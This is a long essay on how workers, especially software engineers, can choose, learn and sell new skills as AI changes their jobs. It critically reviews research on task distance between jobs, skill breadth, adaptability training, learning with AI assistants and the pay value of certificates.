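$$\text{Distance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \,\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

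The distance is 0 if the two have the same mix of tasks and 1 if they have no tasks in common. The same formula works with hours from a diary. The engineer who now spends ten hours a week reviewing instead of coding, because an agent took over that coding, has moved a distance of about 0.24 without changing jobs.

Gathmann and Schönberg found that people who change occupations mostly move to ones with similar tasks, and increasingly so as they gain experience. Pay in the old occupation also predicts pay in the new one better when the two are similar. Workers keep much of what they have learned when they move to a similar occupation, but less as the tasks differ more. They concluded that skills carry over between occupations more than economists had thought. Their data predate today's AI, and most of the workers chose their new occupation, so the results are less informative about someone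 forced into a very different one.

Moving to a similar job helps only if the new job is worth having. A bookkeeper could easily become a payroll clerk, but the same software may be taking over both jobs. In the McKinsey Global Institute report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) therefore rate moves between US occupations by demand for the new occupation, the share of its required skills that the worker already has, whether pay holds up, and how long any legally required credentials take to get.

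According to one report's estimates, about 11 million US workers may have to change occupations over the next decade. All of them have some route into growing work, but only one in seven, or around 1.6 million people, could take it with little or no retraining. Almost half face an "unpaved" pathway, the report's term for one with large gaps in skills, lower pay or extra credentials to get. The shrinking jobs are mostly in office support, retail and transportation, while much of the growth is in healthcare, construction and management, so it isn't surprising that short routes are rare.

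These figures come from a consultancy's model, and Ramírez and colleagues say the figures are not measurements of observed change. The estimate of 11 million could range from 6 to 16 million depending on how fast companies automate. McKinsey also advises companies on adopting AI and retraining staff, so it stands to gain if those companies expect a big upheaval. The four conditions are more useful to workers than the totals, because they can look up each condition for a particular job.

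Job ads suggest that occupations differ in the AI skills they need, so learning one set may not help someone move into many different jobs. Hilman and Koltai (2026), in *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?*, studied AI-related job ads from ten countries, posted between December 2025 and May 2026. In every country, about 75% to 85% of the ads were for technical occupations, which shared a core of Python, SQL (a language for querying databases), machine learning and data analysis. Management jobs needed a narrower set of AI skills, combined with others such as leading teams, and most other work had little connection to the technical core.

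Some of this overlap comes from how Hilman and Koltai collected the ads. Their search terms included Python, SQL and data analysis, so those skills were bound to be common in the results. The ads also cover only six months, so they can't show whether occupations are becoming more alike. But the lack of overlap outside technical work is harder to dismiss, since a search for AI skills should have found them wherever employers wanted them. For now, Python and SQL can help an engineer move to another technical job, but a nurse or a warehouse manager has much less reason to learn them.

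### Specialists and generalists

The case for becoming a generalist is roughly the one Cherny makes from his own team, where even the designer codes. If one person can decide what to build, get it built and judge the result, nobody has to wait for a colleague in another department. The case for specializing is that everyone has access to the same agents, so employers will pay for work that neither the agents nor most people can do. Engineers such as DeVault, who stress planning within a system's constraints, are closer to this view.

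*Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany, 2026) provides some evidence on both. The researchers took a random sample of about 2.4 million US LinkedIn users who had listed at least five skills before 2022, and measured their skills in 2020–22 and what happened to their careers in 2023–25. An algorithm sorted the 16,753 different skills in the profiles into 12 domains, such as finance or healthcare, by grouping skills that often appear together.

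A worker counts as specialized if most of their skills are ones that few other skills build on. Statistics is a general skill in this sense because machine learning and much else builds on it. Diversity is the effective number of domains that a worker's skills cover, where $p_c$ is the share of the skills in domain $c$:

$$\text{Diversity} = \exp\left(-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c\right)$$

A worker whose ten skills are split 8, 1 and 1 across three domains has a diversity of only 1.9, because two of the domains hardly count. Another worker with ten skills split 4, 3 and 3 has a diversity of 3.0.

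Diversity is highest among moderately specialized workers. General managers tend to keep adding skills of the same broad kind, and radiologists have little time left to learn anything besides radiology. Carpanelli and colleagues therefore also compare each worker with others who are about equally specialized. They sort workers into 100 groups by specialization, then divide each person's diversity by the highest in their group. Someone with a diversity of 3 in a group where the maximum is 6 gets a "frontier" score of 0.5.

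The table shows the direction of each result after Carpanelli and colleagues control for age, gender, industry, number of listed skills, LinkedIn activity and several other factors. These estimates cover about 1.6 million of the workers.

| Outcome in 2023–25 | More specialized | More diverse | Broad for their specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pay in their occupation | Higher | Lower | Lower |
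| Promotion | No clear difference | More likely | More likely |
| Move to another role at the same level | More likely | More likely | More likely |
| Same, to a role with less AI exposure | No clear difference | More likely | More likely |
| New skills listed | More | More | More |
| AI skills listed | More likely | Less likely | Less likely |

The last row conflicts with the paper's summary. Carpanelli and colleagues write that workers who are broad for their specialization take up AI skills more. The simple averages do rise with the frontier score, but the relationship reverses with the controls. Their robustness check, which uses cutoffs instead of continuous scores, also links AI skills to specialization. So the study doesn't support telling people to broaden their skills to keep up with AI.

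The other advantages of breadth are real but mostly small. A fairly large difference in diversity (one standard deviation) goes with a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in the chance of moving to another role at the same level, and about 0.2 more new skills. The pay estimates, by contrast, are implausibly large, so their direction is more credible than their size. Taken literally, the estimate for the frontier score would mean about 80% lower pay for each unit of the score.

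These findings are all associations in profiles that people write about themselves. Someone may list skills in many domains because they are already looking for a new job, which would explain why they later move. Someone who moves to a job at the same level may be leaving one that was about to disappear. LinkedIn users are also more educated and more likely to work in offices than Americans in general. The study has only the median pay for each occupation, not individual pay, so a specialist who earns twice as much as others in the same occupation appears to earn the same as them.

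Generalists did move and learn a little more, as Cherny's case would suggest, but specialists were in better-paid occupations and were more likely to add AI skills. This favors specializing for people whose specialty is still in demand. However, the outcome data end in 2025, when agents that could work for hours at a time were still new, so they can't show whether agents will make generalists more valuable. An engineer who is already good at something employers need should probably get better at it and add one or two skills from another domain that make it more useful, such as enough accounting to build software for accountants. If agents are taking over the specialty, breadth matters more, because the engineer will have to move.

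### Checking that employers pay

A skill can be scarce, hard for AI and close to current work and still not raise anyone's pay. To check, the worker can use the job ads saved to track demand and compare the advertised pay in those that list the skill with the pay in the rest. The difference will usually be larger than what the skill itself adds, because employers also ask for more experience in the better-paid jobs. It also helps to ask two or three recent hires whether the skill came up when they negotiated their pay.

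Growth in demand is a poor substitute for this check. Ramírez and colleagues report that demand has grown elevenfold for "AI fluency" and fivefold for adaptability since 2022. But if only one job ad in a thousand mentioned a skill in 2022, it could still be rare after elevenfold growth. Employers can also ask for adaptability without paying more for it, since nearly every applicant will claim to have it.

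### A front-end developer with three options

Suppose a front-end developer, who builds the parts of a website that people see and click, is considering three skills: a newly popular interface framework, server-side work, and machine learning. Server-side work would let the developer follow a change from the web page to the database and test that it is safe to release. The framework would be for the current job, and the other two would lead to new ones.

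| Hours a week | Current job | Full-stack engineer | Machine-learning engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface code | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Server and data code | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Reviewing and testing | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| Work with users and designers | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Statistics and building models | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| **Distance from current job** | **0** | **0.24** | **0.62** |

For the developer, moving to full-stack work is about as large a change in skills as the engineer faced when the agent shifted their work from writing code to reviewing it. Moving to machine learning is more than twice as large a change, and it requires statistics, which the developer doesn't use now.

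The developer then estimates what each skill would cost and bring in. The last column is calculated with the formula for the value of a course, using an interest rate of 4% and assuming that the developer gets to use the skill.

| Skill | Time to learn | Full cost | Extra yearly pay | Estimated half-life | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New framework | 1 month | $2,000 | $1,000 | 1 year | −$700 |
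| Server-side work and testing | 4 months | $6,000 | $5,000 | 3 years | $10,900 |
| Machine learning | 18 months | $45,000 | $20,000 | 4 years | $24,400 |

Machine learning looks best only if the developer is sure of getting a job in it. It breaks even at a 64% chance of getting one and beats server-side work only above about 80%. Hilman and Koltai's results suggest that many others will apply with the same Python and machine learning skills, so server-side work is the better choice unless an employer has already offered a machine learning job. Agents will produce more changes for someone to test, and approving a release comes at the end of their work. The developer can also start using the skill in the current job. The three-year half-life is the least certain estimate, because models are also getting better at finding faults. With a one-year half-life, the skill's value would drop to almost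 nothing.

Choosing the framework would be the mistake of chasing a tool's name. Developers use it to write interface code, which agents already do. It feels safe because it appears in many ads and the distance is zero, but a developer who needs it for an interview can learn enough of it in a few evenings. A skill that can't be described without naming a product will probably last only as long as the product does.

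The developer could also make the mistake of learning to do something the next model will do without help. For example, someone might spend two months working out detailed instructions that get an agent to match a designer's layout exactly, only for a new model to do it from a picture. Refusing to learn anything that AI might do someday would be just as wrong. If working out the instructions took a weekend and saved five hours a week until the new model arrived, it was worth doing.

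## How to learn a new skill quickly, and whether adaptability can be taught

The front-end developer expected to need four months to learn server-side work. If adaptability were one general skill, it would make sense to take a course in it first, because the course would shorten those four months and the time to learn every later skill. Psychologists have used mostly questionnaires to study whether such a skill exists and whether training improves it.

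### What the adaptability scales measure

The standard questionnaire comes from Savickas and Porfeli (2012), in *Career Adapt-Abilities Scale*, who developed it with researchers in 13 countries. It has 24 items, six for each of four parts:

- *Concern* is how far someone looks ahead and prepares for the future.
- *Control* is self-discipline and taking responsibility for decisions.
- *Curiosity* is exploring circumstances and seeking information about opportunities.
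- *Confidence* is being sure of one's ability to solve problems and overcome obstacles.

People rate how strongly they have developed each ability, from "not strong" to "strongest". An item such as "counting on myself" has no wrong answer, so the score depends entirely on how people see themselves. Average scores can't be compared across countries because people in different places use the scale differently.

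Savickas and Porfeli separate the willingness to change, the resources for it, the behavior and the result. They illustrate the first two with a flight attendant who asks passengers in an exit row whether they are willing and able to help. A passenger can honestly answer yes and still fail to open the door, so Savickas and Porfeli don't claim that a high score shows someone has adapted.

In *Career adaptability*, Rudolph, Lavigne and Zacher (2017) combined 90 studies and found that adaptability scores correlate with many good outcomes, including career planning, job satisfaction, self-rated performance and income. Adding these scores to measures of personality and similar traits also improved predictions of various outcomes. Correlations with other questionnaires are often moderate. In *Career Adaptability and Career Decision Self-Efficacy*, which combined 18 studies of 6,339 people, the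 lowest correlation with confidence in making career decisions was 0.36. A correlation of 0.4 means that differences in one score account for 16% of the differences in the other.

Some of that 16% may come from the method, because people who think well of themselves will give high ratings on both questionnaires. Income is harder to explain this way, but a good salary can also make people feel more in control of their careers.

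The four parts may not be as separate as they look. Hirschi, Hermann and Keller (2015), whose study appears in Savickas's collection of abstracts, surveyed 1,260 German university students. They expected each part to go with a matching behavior, such as curiosity with exploring careers, but found no clear match.

### Eight kinds of adapting

For *Adaptability in the workplace* (2000), Pulakos, Arad and colleagues analyzed more than 1,000 incidents in which workers in 21 jobs had to adapt, and sorted them into eight kinds. *The importance of change communication and state motivation when adapting to changes* lists them: solving problems creatively, dealing with uncertainty, learning new tasks and technologies, adapting to other people, adapting to other cultures, adapting to physical conditions, handling stress, and handling emergencies. A questionnaire given to more than 3,000 people in 24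 jobs supported these eight kinds.

When people tell engineers to adapt to AI, they usually mean only one of the eight, learning new tasks and technologies. A paramedic may be very good in an emergency but struggle to learn new scheduling software.

The kinds of adaptability have some common causes. In *Predicting Adaptive Performance*, Pulakos, Schmitt and colleagues (2002) asked supervisors to rate how well 739 military personnel adapted, so the study didn't rely on self-ratings of performance. Cognitive ability and personality both predicted the ratings, and some questions about past experience adapting improved the prediction. Supervisors have biases too, and *Focus on Opportunities and Adaptive Performance* reports that the links with traits such as cognitive ability depend on how researchers measure performance.

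Adaptability seems to involve more than one skill. Some general traits help with many kinds of change, but a short course is unlikely to alter them much. Experience with a particular kind of change also helps, and workers can get more of that experience.

### Trials of adaptability training

Researchers have tried to teach career adaptability. Koen, Klehe and Van Vianen (2012) trained Dutch graduates who were about to look for work. Van der Horst and Klehe (2019), in *Enhancing career adaptive responses among experienced employees*, worked with people whose employer was restructuring. Van der Horst, Klehe and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating a successful school-to-work transition*, tested shorter programs that combined online assessments with one or two workshops. All three studies followed participants for six months.

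| Trial | Trained | Not trained | Result after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koen and colleagues | 32 | 24 | More control and curiosity; better jobs among those who had found one |
| Van der Horst and Klehe | 20 | 28 | More career planning and exploration; no gain in confidence |
| Van der Horst and colleagues | 392 in three groups | 79 | Higher adaptability, which in turn went with better fit, growth and satisfaction at work |

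These results are encouraging but weak. None of the trials was fully randomized, so the people who took the training may have differed from the rest. Koen and colleagues compared job quality only among people who had found work, from a starting group of 56. Part of the difference in control and curiosity arose because the untrained group's scores fell. The largest trial found an indirect effect, meaning that training went with higher adaptability and higher adaptability went with better jobs. This is weaker evidence than finding that trained people ended up in better jobs. A human-resources company supported the research.

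In a randomized trial with 89 American college students, two 90-minute workshops held a week apart raised students' confidence in making career decisions but not their adaptability or career planning. Three hours may be too short. *International Approaches to Careers Interventions* (2021), a review of research on career guidance, also found clearer benefits for short-term outcomes, such as feeling ready for a career, than for adaptability or employment.

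These programs may well help people plan a job search. But the trials measured attitudes, planning and job quality, not how quickly anyone learned a new skill, so the developer can't tell from them whether a course would shorten those four months.

### Why practice seldom transfers far

When learning one thing affects how well someone learns or does another, psychologists call the effect *transfer*. In one of the first experiments on it, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practice estimating the areas of rectangles. In "The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions" (1901), they reported that people improved a lot on similar rectangles and much less on other shapes and sizes.

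"Acquisition of a Memory Skill" (1980), by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, describes a student who could at first repeat back about seven random digits. After more than 230 hours of practice, the student could repeat back 79. The student was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times, so 3492 became a mile in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. When the researchers switched to letters, the student could remember only about six. The student had learned an excellent method for remembering digits, but their general memory was much the same as before.

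Daniel Simons and colleagues found the same problem with commercial brain-training games in their review, "Do 'Brain-Training' Programs Work?" (2016). Players get better at the games, but there is less evidence that they improve at closely related tasks, and little evidence that they improve at distant ones or in everyday life.

Distant transfer does sometimes happen. "The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning" (1988), by Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett, found that graduate students in psychology and medicine got better at statistical reasoning about everyday problems, while chemistry students didn't. But the improvement took years of study, and the students had learned a widely useful subject rather than reasoning in general. This is another argument for the fundamentals in a long degree.

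A course in "learning to learn" can still be worthwhile if it teaches study methods such as self-testing. In "Test-Enhanced Learning" (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students either reread a passage several times or read it once and then try to recall it. The rereaders remembered more than the self-testers after five minutes (83% versus 71%) but less after a week (40% versus 61%). People can use self-testing on almost any subject, provided they remember to do it.

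The way to judge such a course is by the hours it saves. If a person needs $H_0$ hours to reach a given standard in a new skill without the course and $H_1$ hours after it, the share saved is:

$$S = \frac{H_0 - H_1}{H_0}$$

Suppose a 40-hour course in adaptability cuts the time needed to learn each later skill by 10%. Someone learning skills that normally take 100 hours each would recover the 40 hours after four skills. If each skill normally takes 30 hours, they would need fourteen. A school that sells adaptability training should be able to say how much learning time it saves its students, and I doubt many have measured it.

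For most workers, the quickest way to get faster at learning new tools is probably to learn one close to what they already know. The Flash programmers who kept their pay could build on their existing skills because the next technology also required programming.

### What happens when developers learn with AI

AI could make all of this less important if it taught people much faster. In January 2026, Anthropic published a randomized study of how AI affects learning at work. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up, everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code at any time, and the other had none. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

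The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The groups' scores differed most on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the task, and the researchers think they learned by fixing them.

The average hides a wide split. From screen recordings, the researchers sorted people in the AI group by how they used it:

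| Use of AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix the faults | 4 | 31 | 24% |

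The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. Those who asked AI only about concepts finished about three minutes sooner than the group without AI and learned about as much. Those who relied on AI to fix faults took the longest and learned the least.

The study randomized only access to AI, though. People chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The 86% comes from two people. The quiz also came right after the task, so it doesn't show what either group remembered a month later. The 17-point gap is more reliable, and the company that reported it sells AI coding tools, so it had little reason to want that result.

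### Tutors that withhold the answer

Trials in schools also suggest that the AI's design makes a big difference. In "Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning" (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with math practice. Students given an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students who never had AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' input raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did only about as well on the exam as students who never had AI.

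Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported a better result from Harvard in "AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning" (2025). Their 194 physics students learned one topic from an AI tutor and another in a well-run class. The typical gain with the tutor was more than twice as large, and students usually needed less time. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) notes that the tutor made students do the reasoning steps themselves. The tests came soon after the lessons, and experienced teachers had prepared the material, so a worker with an ordinary chatbot shouldn't expect the same gain.

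Easy access to answers seems to be one obstacle to learning a skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. That may be partly because they were already struggling.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice. Stronger signs were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. Those competitions ban AI, so entrants must be able to program without it. The study can't show that this is why they kept improving, but people who expect to be tested without AI have a good reason to practice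 for that.

### Checking work one could not have done

AI lets a beginner produce work on the first day, but checking that work takes knowledge the beginner hasn't learned. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had made possible. Many described doing familiar work faster, but 36.9% described work they couldn't do before. Choudhuri concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves developers to judge it.

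Suppose 10 of every 100 changes an agent makes have a serious fault. If an engineer catches eight of them and a beginner catches three, the beginner lets through seven faults instead of two. The beginner's output looks just as good until something breaks. A second model can catch some of the faults, but Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to rely on a model for this check.

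Employers may not notice that people have stopped learning. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the systems that track AI adoption mostly record people using skills they already have, and provide much less information about whether anyone is forming new ones. In medicine, "never-skilling" refers to the worry that trainees who rely on AI from the start will never develop the skill.

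Workers do not need to learn everything they delegate. If a developer needs a script only once, can easily see whether it worked, and loses nothing if it fails, it is sensible to let an agent write it.

### A procedure for one narrow piece

Learning works best on a *narrow piece*, a skill small enough to learn in weeks or a few months and put to use at once. The studies above suggest five steps:

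1. **Choose a real task.** Someone should want the result, and it should need the skill. Because transfer is mostly short-range, practice should be as close as possible to the work the skill is for.
2. **Attempt it without AI, for a fixed time.** In "When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works" (2021), Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies and found that trying a problem before the lesson usually produced better understanding than having the lesson first. The time limit is there because a complete beginner can get stuck and learn nothing.
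3. **Ask AI for explanation before output.** Ask why the attempt failed, what a concept means, or what would happen if one part changed. Once the explanation makes sense, let the AI write the routine parts and explain each one back to it.
4. **Test yourself without AI,** once at the end and again at least a week later. The test should use new examples, or it will measure memory of the old ones.
5. **Stop at a standard set in advance.** Without one, a nervous learner studies for too long and a confident one stops too soon.

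Suppose a developer wants to learn to evaluate AI agents, which means finding out how reliably an agent does a job and where it fails. The developer's company is considering letting an agent update outdated software libraries, and someone has to judge whether that is safe. The hours and pass mark in this example are illustrative.

| Step | Hours | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | 2 | Picks 20 past updates whose outcomes the team knows |
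| Attempt | 6 | Writes down what counts as success, runs the agent and grades the results by hand |
| Explanation | 8 | Asks AI about the flaws in the attempt, and about sampling error and faulty tests |
| Output | 8 | Has AI write the code that runs and grades the agent, and checks it against the hand grades |
| Test | 4 | Takes two tests without AI, a week apart |
| **Total** | **28** | **Four weeks at seven hours a week** |

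The first attempt will probably contain mistakes the developer can learn from. If the agent succeeds on 14 of 20 updates, the developer might report that it is 70% reliable. But with so few updates, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so another agent that managed 11 might be just as good. The developer may also find that the automatic grader passed an update because the software still started, even though payments no longer worked. An AI asked to build the whole evaluation might have handled both problems, but then the developer wouldn't have known to look for them next time.

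For each test, a colleague prepares 20 recorded runs, each with a grade, and eight of the grades are wrong. The developer has to say which grades are wrong and why. The pass mark is 17 out of 20. A developer who accepted every grade would score only 12, and one who guessed at random would reach 17 about once in 800 tries. A developer who passes both tests should stop studying and evaluate the next agent the company is considering. One who scores 19 and then 13 has mostly forgotten the skill and needs more spaced practice rather than another course.

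The procedure is slower than handing the job to an agent, which might finish it in an afternoon. If the company needs an answer that day, the agent should do the job and someone who already knows how to evaluate agents should check the result. The developer can still go through the steps afterwards on the same updates.

### Signs that the learning has failed

The most common failure in learning a skill with AI is probably producing polished work that the worker can't explain. Workers find this hard to notice in themselves because the work gets done and colleagues are pleased. A developer can check quickly by changing one requirement and predicting, without AI, what will break. A developer who has no idea is relying on the AI agent and hasn't learned the skill.

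Another failure is starting many courses and never using them. In "The MOOC Pivot" (2019), Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found that about 3% of people who joined free online courses from Harvard and MIT in 2017–18 completed them. Dropping out isn't always a failure, since someone may learn what they need by week two and leave. But a person who has begun six courses in a year and can't name a piece of work that used any of them has been taking courses for reassurance. I'd drop all six and pick one task to work on.

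Old skills can also fade while someone learns new ones. Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined research on this in "Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention" (1998) and found that after more than a year without practice, the average person performed about as well as the weakest 8% had at the end of training.

AI can cause this kind of disuse in people who still do the job every day. In "Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy" (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, but the doctors were experienced and the drop came within months.

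An engineer doesn't need to keep up every old skill, but reading code and finding faults are worth maintaining. Someone who always reads the agent's explanation first will get less practice at both. An engineer can practice them by reviewing one change a week before reading the agent's notes, then comparing the two, which takes perhaps an hour.

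## How to move from a new skill to a new job

A developer who has learned to evaluate AI agents earns nothing extra from the skill until someone pays for work that uses it. The payer could be the developer's current team, another department, a new employer or a freelance client. The table compares these routes for a skill that a person can learn in a few months. The times are rough estimates.

| Route | Main cost | Time until the skill is in use | Evidence |
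|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the present job | A few hours a week | Weeks | Surveys |
| Another job in the same company | Time away from the old job's next promotion | Months | Companies' own accounts |
| A new employer | A job search and often lower starting pay | Months to a year | Randomized trials and earnings records |
| Freelance work | Unpaid hours finding clients | Days to months | Data from freelance platforms, small surveys |

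Changing employers is the most expensive route, but it has the best evidence because governments and charities fund studies of people who have to do it. There is much less research on people who take on new tasks at their current employer, although this is the sensible place for most employed workers to start.

### Staying with the present employer

If the developer's company lets an agent update its software libraries, someone will have to keep checking the agent, and the developer can ask for that task. The developer stays paid throughout, and if the skill is less useful than expected, has lost only a few weeks of part-time study. The company benefits at once and may not share the gain, so it helps to agree in advance on when to review the developer's pay. If the review doesn't lead to a raise, the developer still has a record of real work to show another employer.

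Workers who use AI in their current job may also be less likely to lose it. Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* (2026) reports Gallup data showing that people who didn't use AI were significantly more likely to be laid off, especially in technology. The data don't establish that avoiding AI caused the layoffs, as the headline implies. A company in financial trouble may both cut staff and put off buying AI tools, and in that case learning the tools wouldn't have saved anyone's job.

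A move inside the company is a bigger step, but colleagues can vouch for the worker and the salary usually carries over. LinkedIn has organized such moves through a "full stack builder" program, which Tomer Cohen, then its chief product officer, described in late 2025. The program teaches people to take a product from idea to release by themselves instead of passing it between product managers, designers and engineers. Cherny forecast this merging of roles, and here the employer supplies both the training and the work that uses it. But Cohen's account doesn't show whether participants earn more or whether other employers want them. Few companies advertise for a full stack builder, so someone who leaves LinkedIn with that title will need finished products to show what it means.

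Many companies have internal courses that few employees look at. *How to Engage People on Reskilling*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an experiment at Vodafone in which a message about how reskilling mattered for people's careers made them 14.7% more likely to explore reskilling on the company's internal site. If 20 in 100 employees would have looked anyway, about 23 would look after getting the message. The message cost nothing, but employees who browse courses still have much to do before they change jobs.

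### Freelancing without an employer's support

Freelancers can sell a narrow skill as soon as they find a client, and they can sell several skills at once. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) surveyed 52 online freelancers in Nairobi, Kenya, and interviewed 20 of them. The freelancers did writing, transcription, virtual assistance and software development for clients who were mostly abroad. Many worked in several fields to protect themselves when demand in one fell. Some filled gaps with short jobs labeling data for AI companies. Marvin, a web developer, noticed that one platform was hiring Kenyans to judge AI answers in Swahili.

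About 79% of the freelancers thought they could probably or definitely take their skills to new work if AI replaced part of what they did, which is close to what career advisers mean by adaptability. But those with more control over their workload and more satisfaction with their finances tended to be more confident of finding enough work over the next six months. Years of freelancing made no clear difference. Jasper, who had used an established reputation to start a firm, said the team could now build three websites in a week instead of a month. Iris, a virtual assistant whose work was less secure, worried about paying the bills if clients automated it.

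Confidence was also a poor guide to whether work would last. In March 2024 Theo, a software and web developer, told Latif that AI was making everything easier. By the end of September, Theo was struggling to find similar work and considering video editing and marketing. A freelancer who changes fields this way has to pay for their own training and find new clients, while earning little in the meantime. They also lose some of the benefit of their reputation, since reviews from software clients may not impress someone who needs a video editor.

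Spreading work over several tasks protects a freelancer only if AI doesn't reduce demand for all of them at once. Latif cites research on Upwork, a large freelance platform, which found that freelance writers got 4.7% fewer jobs and earned 5.1% less per month after ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand fell for both writing and coding, and that many writers had begun bidding for programming jobs. A freelancer who did both would have been less protected than it seemed.

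Advertised rates also don't account for unpaid hours. Latif estimates that unpaid tasks, such as writing proposals, range from 20% of the work for virtual assistants to 35% for writers. At 30%, someone who charges $20 an hour earns $14 for each hour worked.

The study usefully describes how people move between narrow skills, but it can't show how well the strategy works. Latif looked for active freelancers and found some of them through others, so people who had already given up are missing. The survey recorded opinions at one time and didn't track anyone's income. The fieldwork also took place in 2024, before AI agents could work unaided for hours. Theo's later message is the only evidence of what happened afterwards, and it suggests the opposite of what the survey found.

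### What an online certificate is worth

Prospective employers can't watch applicants work, so applicants look for proof of their skill. *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) describes the largest experiment on certificates. It covered 880,000 people who had completed business or computing courses on Coursera, an online learning platform, between September 2022 and March 2023. All of them lived in developing countries or had no college degree.

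Everyone in the experiment had already earned a certificate. Coursera randomly chose half of them, sent them up to two notifications urging them to add it to their LinkedIn profile, and gave them a way to do so in two clicks. The experiment therefore tests the effect of showing a certificate and doesn't measure the value of taking the course.

Athey and Palikot looked up the LinkedIn profiles of about 40,000 participants 8 to 12 months later. About 17% of those who hadn't received the notifications reported a new job, and the notifications raised that share by one percentage point, or about 6%. For jobs in technology or management, the share rose by 1.2 points from 13%. These are good results for two messages that cost almost nothing to send.

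Most people ignored the notifications. The share who displayed a certificate rose by only 2.8 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives this as 17 percentage points, but 17% is the relative increase.) If the whole gain in jobs came from those few extra people, displaying a certificate raised their chance of a new job by about 24 points, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 50.

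The notifications helped people with the weakest job prospects most. Among the third whom Athey and Palikot's model rated least likely to find a job, the notifications raised the share who reported one by 1.3 percentage points, from 11%. Among the third with the best prospects, 32% would have reported a job without the notifications, and the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. An experienced American engineer is more like the second group, and probably has better evidence of skill than a course certificate.

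Only about one in eight of all 880,000 learners had a certificate that anyone else opened from LinkedIn. Adding a certificate to your profile takes a minute and is worth doing, but it doesn't replace applying for jobs.

### Whether certificates add up

Someone who learns one narrow skill at a time can easily collect five or ten certificates. Whether employers pay more for the tenth depends on the kind of credential and whether it fits the job. *The market value of non-degree credentials* (Levy Yeyati, Seyal and Henn, 2025) compared pay across 37.7 million American résumés. It counted a credential as relevant if people in the worker's occupation hold it unusually often.

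| Group | First relevant credential | Each further relevant one |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 3.8% higher pay | 1.0% |
| Workers without a bachelor's degree | 6.8% | More than for graduates |
| Early-career workers | About 6% | More than 2% |
| Experienced workers | Less than early-career workers | Close to zero |

A first credential unrelated to the job is associated with 1.8% higher pay, and further unrelated ones with no additional gain or with lower pay. By these averages, a worker with five relevant credentials would earn about 7.8% more, while one with five irrelevant credentials would earn at most 1.8% more. On a $60,000 salary, that is about $4,680 a year compared with at most $1,080.

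Additional credentials don't always come with higher pay, even when they're relevant to the job. Each certification that fits the job, usually earned by passing an outside body's test, is associated with higher pay. With certificates and badges for finishing a course, only the first brings a gain, whether or not it fits the job. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that the first badge shows employers that someone is willing to learn, and later ones only repeat this. So a series of course certificates mostly doesn't build a qualification that employers recognize, though a few well-chosen certification exams may.

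These results compare different people, and ambitious workers probably both collect more credentials and earn more. People also leave out credentials they think are worthless, which makes the remaining ones look better. The finding that irrelevant credentials did not raise pay is more convincing, because it held even among people who thought them worth listing.

Even with an average gain of 3.8%, most credentials may be worth very little. In *Holding Credentials Accountable To Outcomes*, Sigelman, Schneider and colleagues (2025) used 65 million career records to assess short credentials and found that only about one in eight brought a material gain in pay, meaning a rise of at least 10% that holders wouldn't otherwise have had (The Washington Times, 2025). The top tenth of credentials raised pay by nearly $5,000 a year. The Burning Glass Institute, a nonprofit that studies the labor market,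 produced the report with the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

A 10% pay rise is a high bar for a course that may cost less than $100, and some people take a course to enter a field where pay starts low. Burning Glass Institute's *Measuring What Matters* therefore also counts credentials that help people enter a field or move up later. By this broader measure, about one in three credentials works. Which measure matters more to a worker depends on whether they need a raise now or want to enter a new field.

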